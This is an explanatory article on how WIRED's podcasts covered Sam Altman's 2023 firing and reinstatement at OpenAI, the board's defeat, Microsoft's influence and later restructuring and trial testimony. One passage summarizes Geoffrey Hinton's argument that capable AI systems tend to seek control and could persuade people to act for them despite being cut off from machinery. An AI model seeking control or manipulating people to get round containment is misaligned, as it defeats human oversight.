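# Michael Calore and WIRED's podcasts on the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

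## What happened at OpenAI, and when did Calore's podcasts cover it?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. People inside OpenAI came to call those days "the blip". The episode tested an unusual arrangement in which a charity's directors could dismiss the head of one of the world's leading AI companies for the sake of the charity's mission, whatever the company's investors thought.

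Michael Calore is an editor at the American technology magazine WIRED and has co-hosted its weekly podcast under two names. At the time of the firing it was called *Gadget Lab*, and he hosted it with Lauren Goode. The show mostly covered consumer technology, such as phones, headsets and doorbell cameras, and usually ended with recommendations from the hosts and a guest. In October 2024 WIRED replaced it with *Uncanny Valley*, a show about the people, power and influence of Silicon Valley, and Zoë Schiffer joined as a third host. Calore often asks the questions while Goode and Schiffer tell the story, so opinions aired on the podcast are not necessarily his.

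### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The cost of computers became a problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and for years the chief scientist, testified in 2026 that when an OpenAI bot beat an elite video-game player in 2017, it convinced the founders they would "need a big computer" to get further, and they began to discuss for-profit structures (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor undercuts what witnesses said about 2023.

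In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which took investors' money and came to employ most of the staff. Investors' returns were capped, which Fortune (2023) attributed to OpenAI's wish to limit their profit motive. The nonprofit's board oversaw the subsidiary and was responsible for advancing the mission. Most of the board's members were independent directors with no equity in the company, and the board could dismiss the chief executive.

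Microsoft was the main investor. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the same trial that it had made three investments totalling $13 billion, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, the last worth $10 billion. In exchange, Microsoft got a licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, a share of profits, payments for the use of its cloud computers, and a part in "major decisions" that affected commercialisation. The early agreements gave it no rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Microsoft also had no seat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023.

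OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a reorganisation in October 2025 that turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. When the reorganisation closed, the nonprofit held 26 per cent of the corporation and Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, though the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

### From Thursday night to the following Tuesday

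On the evening of Thursday 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day. Also on Thursday, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), OpenAI reportedly approached Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and picked her to succeed him.

Sutskever convened the call at about noon on Friday, California time, with most of the board present. They told Altman that he was fired and that the news would soon be public. OpenAI announced the firing half an hour later, according to CNN (2023). Microsoft had learned of it about a minute before the public did. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", gave no example, and named Murati interim chief executive "effective immediately". Four directors had voted, all in favour: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran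 the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman, but expected him to stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. He resigned that night.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause of Altman's firing was not "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Microsoft publicly backed "Mira and their team". Reporters heard that Altman was planning a new venture and that the board was having second thoughts.

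Altman returned to the building on Sunday, wearing a guest badge, to negotiate his reinstatement, with Nadella reportedly mediating. His side reportedly gave the board until 5 p.m. to agree to terms that included a board seat for Microsoft. The talks collapsed. The board then appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Murati returned to her old post. According to both *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks she made at a Bloomberg conference, she had spent her weekend in charge trying to get Altman reinstated. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. Because these events happened around midnight, some chronologies date Shear's appointment to the 19th and others to the 20th.

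On Monday morning, hundreds of employees signed a letter calling on the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft otherwise. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever, who had convened the call on Friday, said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Shear promised an independent investigation into how it came about.

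Just after ten on Tuesday night, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return, with a "new initial board", in a post quoted by Willison (2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the board. The other two members were Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

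A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor formally confirming Altman's return and announcing that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats. Taylor also promised a review of the affair, which the board assigned to the law firm WilmerHale in December.

### The podcast's coverage, by date

*Gadget Lab* normally came out on Thursdays, and the timing was unlucky. The episode of 16 November, the eve of the firing, was about three young hackers who had knocked much of the American internet offline in 2016. The following Thursday was Thanksgiving, by which time the board had already agreed to take Altman back. WIRED kept the old episodes on the same feed when it renamed the show, so the episode lists of WIRED's *Uncanny Valley* show what the programme did next:

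- 23 November 2023: a borrowed episode of *The New Yorker Radio Hour*, first broadcast two days earlier, in which the writer Joshua Rothman interviews Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about where the technology is going.
- 30 November to 21 December 2023: four episodes on other subjects, namely coffee equipment, text messaging between iPhones and Android phones, Russian propaganda built on fake celebrity quotes, and the hosts' favourite things of the year.
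- 28 December 2023: a recording from WIRED's thirtieth-anniversary event, in which Steven Levy, the magazine's editor at large, talks to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had once sat on OpenAI's board. The turmoil at OpenAI is one of their subjects.
- 17 October 2024: the last *Gadget Lab*, on collars that claim to translate for pets.
- 31 October 2024: the first full *Uncanny Valley*, on Mark Zuckerberg's change of wardrobe.
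- 5 December 2024: "In Sam Altman We Trust?", with Calore, Goode and Schiffer, 41 minutes long.
- 3 July 2025: the same episode again.

The material here includes no full-length discussion of the firing by Calore from the time it was happening or the weeks that followed. There is none from January or February 2024 either, when the entries in the feed of WIRED's *Uncanny Valley* covered topics such as abortion pills, the Las Vegas electronics show, Bitcoin tracing and the chipmaker Nvidia. Other technology podcasts covered the firing sooner. The Verge's *Emergency podcast* (2023), more than an hour long, came out on Monday 20 November, when nobody knew whether Altman would end up at Microsoft or back at OpenAI.

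The Thanksgiving episode is at most a partial exception. The notes to WIRED's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) include a paragraph that calls the week's events "extraordinary" and mentions "fierce debates" over how much ethics should steer the company. Below it are the social-media handles of Goode, Calore and Tom Simonite, another WIRED editor. Simonite's comes first, where the show normally put its guest, and he has no other obvious connection with a *New Yorker* interview, so he probably recorded an introduction with one or both of the hosts. It is unclear from the notes who spoke, but they contain none of the recommendations that closed an ordinary episode, which suggests that any introduction was short. The written paragraph on the week's events is not good evidence of Calore's opinion.

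The December 2024 episode is therefore almost the only source for what the hosts thought of the affair. With a year's hindsight, they knew that Altman had won and that Sutskever and Murati had left the company, but they did not yet have the sworn testimony of 2026.

### The retelling of December 2024

In its description of *In Sam Altman We Trust?* (2024), WIRED calls Altman "the king of generative artificial intelligence" and asks whether he is the person to trust with the technology. The programme follows him from his Midwestern childhood through his early start-up and years in venture capital to OpenAI, and treats his firing and return there as the crisis of the story. WIRED's *In Sam Altman We Trust?* (2025) is a repeat with the same title and description.

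The hosts held, plausibly, that the firing had reached people who had never heard of Altman. ChatGPT is the most likely reason. The product was a year old, and Taylor wrote in his message of 29 November that it had made AI part of daily life "for hundreds of millions of people". Few of them had any reason to know who ran the company, but they used its product, so the dispute drew attention outside the business pages in a way that one at a firm selling software to other firms would not have. Altman remained much less famous than ChatGPT even later. When the Musk trial opened in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that fewer of the potential jurors knew who Altman was than knew Musk, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT. The trial then made public a text exchange from the blip in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

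The hosts make two mistakes in retelling the five days. They place Murati's appointment after the negotiations over Altman's return, but the board named her in the same announcement that dismissed him. They also leave out Shear, the second interim chief executive. These mistakes are understandable, because two interim chief executives in one weekend are hard to keep straight, and other journalists have simplified the story too. The Columbia Journalism Review's summary of 30 November 2023, written closer to the events, mentioned only one interim chief, who had lasted less than 72 hours. Piedmont Exedra, which had court testimony to draw on, wrote in 2026 that the board had fired both Altman and Brockman, though Brockman resigned.

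The errors hardly affect the question in the episode's title, whether Altman deserves trust, but they matter more to anyone trying to understand how the board lost. The directors had approached Murati about replacing Altman the night before they fired him, whereas the hosts' order of events suggests that they had no successor ready and turned to her, the nearest deputy, only after negotiations. The board had the legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive and used it twice in three days, but both of its choices ended up helping Altman return. The directors praised Murati warmly in public, and within two days she was working to undo their decision. They then appointed an outsider, who held the post for about two days and whom Altman later thanked for a "key and constructive role in helping us reach this outcome".

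## How did they explain the board's defeat and Microsoft's part in it?

In the December 2024 episode, Schiffer said that the board "was not in a real sense able to push him out", although it had the legal right to do so. This is literally wrong, since the board did push Altman out, and he was gone for most of five days. But she was right that the board's power was limited, because the company's value lay mostly in its staff and the directors could not make them stay.

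### How the vote came undone

Brockman resigned on the night of the firing. A board that fires a founder can expect some of his friends to leave and can usually survive it, but Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat of departures much larger.

Nadella testified in 2026 that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. Matching the staff's pay and equity would have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported from the trial. Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. People who quit over a boss's dismissal normally risk losing their salary, their shares and the company of their colleagues, but Microsoft's offer greatly reduced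 those risks for OpenAI's staff.

The letter to the board followed on Monday. The number of employees who had signed rose during the day from more than 500 (InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*) to 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the evening (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they themselves "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. That wording committed nobody to leaving, and signing became safer as more colleagues signed, so the total probably overstates how many would have left.

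The board could not risk finding out whether the staff would really leave. If everyone who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company of 23 people. One commentator, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), expected "a shell of what it once was". The researchers would have carried on building the same kind of AI at Microsoft, where no charity's directors could stop them, so even a director who cared only about the charity's mission had a reason to give in. Sutskever's testimony fits this reading. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a last desperate attempt.

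Microsoft did not need OpenAI's staff to move en masse, because its offer to hire them put pressure on the board whether or not anyone accepted. While the staff's letter circulated, investors were still trying to get Altman reinstated, and Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose this, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

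### Microsoft as the rich parent

The hosts traced Microsoft's influence to the cost of computing. Calore said the need for computing power "created a shift" at OpenAI. Schiffer explained that the founders had failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, so they set up a hybrid, with a business under the nonprofit. Goode jokingly compared Microsoft to a rich parent.

The outline is correct. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Microsoft's first investment was about 26 times that. Control was a difficulty as well as money. Sutskever testified that Musk was willing to have OpenAI run for profit if he controlled it and held more than half of the financial stake. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

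Goode misdates Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Microsoft made it in 2019, according to Quartz (2026), so the company was an investor almost from the start of OpenAI's hybrid structure.

The larger problem with the joke is that Microsoft depended on OpenAI in a way that a rich parent does not depend on a child. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development, GeekWire reported. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without one. In an April 2022 email, he had worried about Microsoft becoming the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM's early partnership on the personal computer had made Microsoft, its supplier, the more powerful company. Microsoft also had a lot of money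 at stake. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment.

The hosts also left out that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Its contractual role in "major decisions" evidently did not include choosing the chief executive. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff, but it had no right to overrule the board. A listener who hears only about a rich parent could easily conclude that it did.

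The omission also matters for what came next. When Altman returned, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, got only a board observer, who could follow discussions but not vote. It also had informal influence. In the days after the firing, Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to competitors: Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board. One candidate he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Legally it could have, but Microsoft had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire workforce, which gave the board good reason to listen.

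### Could a better-prepared board have won?

There is a good case that the directors lost because they prepared badly and explained themselves even worse, although Schiffer's remark makes their defeat sound inevitable.

The directors did have a written case against Altman. Sutskever had compiled a report at the request of other directors, and they relied on it in part when they voted. But they gave the public a single phrase about candour, with no example, and could not satisfy the head of their main investor even in private. They also picked a successor without making sure that she supported the decision. The staff objected partly to this handling of the dismissal. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes their letter, which attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". With the same legal powers, the directors could have told Microsoft and the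 senior managers beforehand, given them specifics, and appointed someone ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon. Some of the 747 might then have waited to hear more.

Sutskever's behaviour weakens this argument, because he knew the evidence as well as anyone, having written much of it down, and still changed sides. By Monday the accuracy of the charges no longer mattered much, because the staff were threatening to leave either way. A full explanation could have helped only if the board had given it at the start, before Microsoft made its offer and so many employees signed the letter.

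OpenAI's structure also made good preparation more necessary than it would be elsewhere. At an ordinary company, an investor with $13 billion at stake would probably have a director on the board, who would hear complaints about the chief executive for months and perhaps vote on them. OpenAI kept investors off its board to protect the mission, so the directors could act without Microsoft's consent, but nothing stopped Microsoft from working against them the next day. The directors needed to persuade people they had no obligation to consult, and they seem hardly to have tried. On this evidence, the board's position was weak but not hopeless, and Schiffer's phrase describes the situation on Monday better than on Friday.

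### What the board could do now

OpenAI has since changed this structure. In December 2024, the month of the episode, it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation over which the nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions before allowing a revised plan in October 2025, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan.

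The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

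Ownership is separate from these powers. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, because control comes from the Class N stock.

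Microsoft's gains were commercial. The cap on its returns disappeared. According to a joint statement by the two companies (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, which the early agreements had excluded. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it should depend less on OpenAI in any future crisis than it did in 2023.

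Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this. He had asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, 18 May 2026. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026).

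The board still has the legal means to dismiss the chief executive, but doing so looks harder in practice than in 2023, mainly because of who the directors are. The corporation's directors can dismiss him, and if they refused, the Foundation could replace them, which OpenAI says the Foundation can do at any time. The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the corporation's board, an overlap that *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Four votes were enough to fire Altman in 2023. A simple majority would now take five votes on the corporation's board or six on the Foundation's, and D'Angelo is the only remaining director who has voted to fire him before.

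The directors' duties have changed too. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. Now it has absolute priority only on safety and security issues, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Directors might therefore disagree about whether removing a chief executive for misleading the board is a safety matter or an ordinary business decision in which the shareholders' money counts.

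Shareholders can also now remove directors of the corporation by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. Based on the stakes held in October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation did not own, which was impossible without Microsoft's votes.

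Some critics go too far in dismissing the nonprofit's control as empty. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called it "illusory" in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The board tried to do that when it fired Altman, though it failed. Kolter also testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But delaying a product is a much smaller step than removing the company's chief executive, and it gives nobody a reason to resign.

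A stock market listing would further constrain OpenAI's board. OpenAI, which investors value at $852 billion, had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing. Even if they do, the board of a listed OpenAI would have to explain firing its chief executive to public shareholders as well as to staff and Microsoft, and a one-sentence explanation about candour would probably not satisfy them.

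## Did the hosts see a fight between safety and profit?

To some extent, they did. WIRED's notes to the *Gadget Lab* episode of 23 November 2023 presented the firing partly as an argument about ethics, and a year later the hosts described rival camps in AI, some cautious and some in a hurry. But the hosts did not claim to know why the directors voted to fire Altman. Several of the people involved have since explained, most of them under oath, mainly saying that they could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety.

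### Hinton in November, Hoffman in December

In the November notes, WIRED mentioned the debates over ethics and predicted that uncertainty about how to approach AI would persist in the industry long after the drama ended. In their announcement, the directors had complained about Altman's candour but had not mentioned ethics.

The choice of interview encouraged the same reading. Listeners who had followed the news all week and then heard a pioneer of the field warn that AI might take over could easily conclude that the directors had fired Altman because of that danger.

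In the interview that WIRED borrowed, Hinton argued that a capable AI system will tend to seek control whatever its makers asked of it. A system is more effective if it can set itself smaller goals on the way to a big one, as a traveller who wants to fly home must first get to an airport, and more control helps with almost any goal. Nobody knows how to give a system goals that would stop it from ever wanting to take over. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Hinton thought that cutting the system off from physical machinery would not help, because it could persuade people to act for it. He considered it reasonable to say that the world would be better off without the technology, but too late to stop it, since nations were competing and AI was so useful in fields such as medicine.

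Hinton's argument gives a board little reason to fire anyone. If no nation can stop AI, a charity in San Francisco cannot either, and Hinton said he had no advice to give. At most, his argument is a reason to want careful people in charge, and the programme did not present Altman as careless. Joshua Rothman, the interviewer, talked about people who say that nobody can stop AI and then propose pausing it for six months. David Remnick, who presents the *Radio Hour*, asked whether he meant people like Altman. Rothman said yes, but added that he did not think they were being cynical.

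The show returned to OpenAI on 28 December with WIRED's *Live on Stage* (2023), in which Steven Levy, rather than Calore, interviewed Reid Hoffman and Fei-Fei Li. They had spoken on 5 December, two weeks after Altman's return. "I still don't think we fully know," Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, said of the board's reasons for firing Altman, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2023). He thought the world was in "a much better place" with Altman back in the job. CNBC quoted only Hoffman on the crisis.

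Hoffman was not neutral. He sat on Microsoft's board, and since the firing he had been in touch with Altman but with none of OpenAI's directors. But he also had a grievance against Altman, who had insisted that he leave OpenAI's board that spring, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), and he had co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection. His praise for Altman therefore counts a little more than a loyal friend's would.

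Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Hoffman was still a director for the first months of that year, so his puzzlement means that either Sutskever had not told him about these doubts or Hoffman knew about them and did not tell the audience.

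By then, reporters had offered at least four explanations, which CNBC listed. Bloomberg had written about Altman's efforts to raise money for a chip company, Reuters about a technical breakthrough that employees had reported to the board, and The New Yorker about a disagreement between Altman and Toner. Only The New York Times' explanation, that Sutskever thought Altman paid too little attention to the technology's risks, was plainly about safety.

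### The camps and the good guys

In WIRED's December 2024 episode, Goode sorted people in AI into believers in AGI, accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restraints) and the cautious. This grouping is useful for a newcomer, but the camps overlap, because believing in AGI is a forecast while caution and accelerationism are opinions about how fast to go. Hinton, for example, expected machines to become much smarter than people, and that frightened him.

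Calore said that OpenAI's founders saw themselves as the good guys. Goode asked whether "good" meant giving everyone access to the technology or studying the harm it might do. Schiffer answered that the founders thought of themselves as "value aligned", meaning that their values made them fit to build the technology.

Goode's question was sharp because her two versions of "good" can conflict. A company that gives everyone its most powerful model also gives it to people who will misuse it. OpenAI's official mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not settle which version should come first. Schiffer's answer does not either, but it is probably closer to how the founders thought.

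Altman gave another version in 2026, when he testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The remark suited his defence, since he was accusing Musk of having wanted that control for himself, but it fits badly with "value aligned". If good intentions are not enough, someone has to be able to check on the person in charge, and in 2023 the directors complained that they could not check on Altman.

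Both sides could also appeal to OpenAI's mission. When the directors announced the firing, they said that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission". Sutskever, who voted for the firing and then for Altman's return, told the court in 2026 that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

The hosts also discussed the people who had left OpenAI for rival companies. Some of these departures fit the idea that the more cautious people were leaving. Sutskever left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, but that was in 2021, well before the firing.

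One episode from the blip fits Goode's map less well. After Altman's removal, the remaining board members met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it, Reuters reported, though he and Anthropic would seem to belong in the same camp on that map. People who share a worry about AI may still want to run their own company, and a departure alone does not show which motive was stronger.

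### Why did the directors vote to fire him?

People have explained the firing as a dispute over safety, a loss of trust in Altman's candour or a personal struggle for power. Loss of trust has the most evidence behind it. In the original announcement, OpenAI said that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". In a 52-page document for the other directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that others at the company copied his dishonesty.

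Murati, who was not on the board, gave similar evidence. A lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, and she replied, "Not always." She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

These accounts are less independent than they look. Toner said that the decision began with Sutskever raising his concerns, and Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". (At least one director therefore had some reason to expect Murati's support, which makes choosing her as interim chief executive look less careless.) Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, but both worked for Altman's return in 2023, so it is hard to believe that they had simply invented the charges to get rid of him.

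Altman denies the accusation, and the jury in *Musk v. Altman* did not have to decide whether it was true. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He blamed "misunderstandings", said he was unaware of some of the allegations, and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

The WilmerHale review also attributed the firing to lost trust. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found "a breakdown in trust" and concluded that the directors' announcement had accurately given their reasons. That finding concerns what the directors believed and doesn't settle whether Altman had in fact misled them. The lawyers also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors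 had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The haste is odd because Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence. Presumably the full board moved fast only after his long preparation.

According to the same summary, the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. O'Brien and Hadero reported that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, repeated the point about safety to reporters but said the old board had "acted in good faith". This is the best evidence against the safety explanation, but a committee of the new board commissioned the review, and the announcement of its findings also gave Altman back his seat as a director. The committee released only a summary, so readers cannot see how the lawyers weighed what the old directors told them.

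Those directors' later statements make it difficult to leave safety out of an account of the firing. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "virtually impossible" for the directors to know how well the processes worked, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, a complaint that Hetzner (2024) put in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. McCauley testified to growing doubts about the board's control over the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour did not help with "any grand goal", including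 building AGI safely.

Murati gave the most concrete example, testifying that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. That was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. The directors may not have known of this when they voted, but it is the kind of thing they said they were worried about.

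The review and the directors can both be right. A board can have no complaint about the safety of any product and still decide that it cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety. This problem was more serious at OpenAI than it would be at most companies, because the directors were responsible for a mission that depended on building AGI safely and had to rely heavily on Altman for information. Safety was therefore probably a large part of why his candour mattered so much to them, even if no disagreement about a product or a release date led to the vote.

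The power-struggle explanation is closest to Altman's own. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal", and McCauley said the directors had heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup". There had been fights over who sat on the board. Altman had pushed Hoffman out, and the directors had reportedly disagreed for months about whom to appoint to vacant seats. Sutskever's complaints that executives were set against one another also sound partly like office politics.

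But if the directors wanted power, they acted strangely. None of the four took Altman's job, and the three independent directors held no equity in the company. Within days Sutskever was supporting Altman's return, and the remaining directors were discussing whether to hand OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. The board and Altman did struggle over whether it could supervise him, as Toner's remark about "resistance" suggests, but that struggle is hard to separate from the loss of trust.

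Profit has the least support as a cause of the firing. Toner complained that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, but she was objecting to his failure to disclose it. The WilmerHale lawyers ruled out the company's finances as a reason for the vote.

The hosts' description of the camps is still fairly accurate, as is their account of founders convinced of their own good values. Sutskever and McCauley both spoke in court about the safety of AGI, and Altman still defends OpenAI's founding ideals. The later testimony casts doubt on WIRED's notes of November 2023, but it doesn't contradict the hosts, because they did not say which camp the board had acted for. A listener could still conclude that the cautious camp had voted out an accelerationist. A fight between safety and profit better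 describes the days after the vote, when the directors were defending a charity's authority against Microsoft and employees who held shares.

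## Whom did they think should hold power over AI?

The hosts were clearer about who should not hold power over AI than about who should. Near the end of WIRED's December 2024 episode, all three declined to trust Altman with the technology. Goode considered the question as a user, and Schiffer as a reporter who had watched Altman's colleagues leave. Calore objected to what the whole business was doing in pursuit of profit.

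### Goode's bargain and Schiffer's doubt

Goode weighed what people give up when they use a product like ChatGPT against what they get. That approach is natural for a technology reviewer, since users of free email and social networks have made similar trades for years. But it only covers people who use the product. An illustrator whose style a model imitates, or a family living beside a new data centre, has given something up without agreeing to it.

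Schiffer pointed to the colleagues who had left OpenAI, and she also doubted that any one person should hold so much power. The departures count against Altman in particular, and a chief executive whom colleagues trusted would resolve that concern, but her doubt about one person holding so much power would apply to any replacement. She thought Altman took his responsibility seriously, but a conscientious person can still have too much power.

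The sworn testimony of 2026 strengthened her case against Altman himself, since Sutskever and Murati described behaviour by him that could easily drive colleagues away. Her broader doubt echoes Altman's own testimony. That year, in the Channels with Peter Kafka episode *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*, two journalists who had profiled Altman for The New Yorker discussed whether people could trust him with the power AI may bring, and whether they should trust anyone with it.

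### Calore's list of harms

Calore complained that OpenAI was chasing profit without facing the harm that came with it. He granted that the technology had produced useful productivity tools, but he weighed them against lost jobs, the copying of creative work, AI's energy and water use, and deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people).

The list does not include machine takeover, the danger Hinton had described on the same feed a year earlier. Calore was worried about things that were already happening or close to happening. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, similarly argued in Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025) that Silicon Valley warns of science-fiction threats while the real risks are already here.

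Profit explains some of these harms better than others. A charity training the same model would need as much electricity and cooling water, and its chatbot would compete for the same office jobs. The profit motive has more effect on how quickly a company releases its products and whether it pays for the work it trains them on.

WIRED had its own interest in that last point, because its owner, Condé Nast, licenses content to OpenAI, as the hosts disclosed. Calore was therefore objecting to the copying of creative work while his employer was selling OpenAI permission to use some. The hosts still criticized Altman. The deal suggests that OpenAI will pay a large publisher with an archive and lawyers, but that offers little reassurance to a freelance illustrator. Other publishers have gone to court instead. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces *Reveal*, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft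 when it released the interview with Hao.

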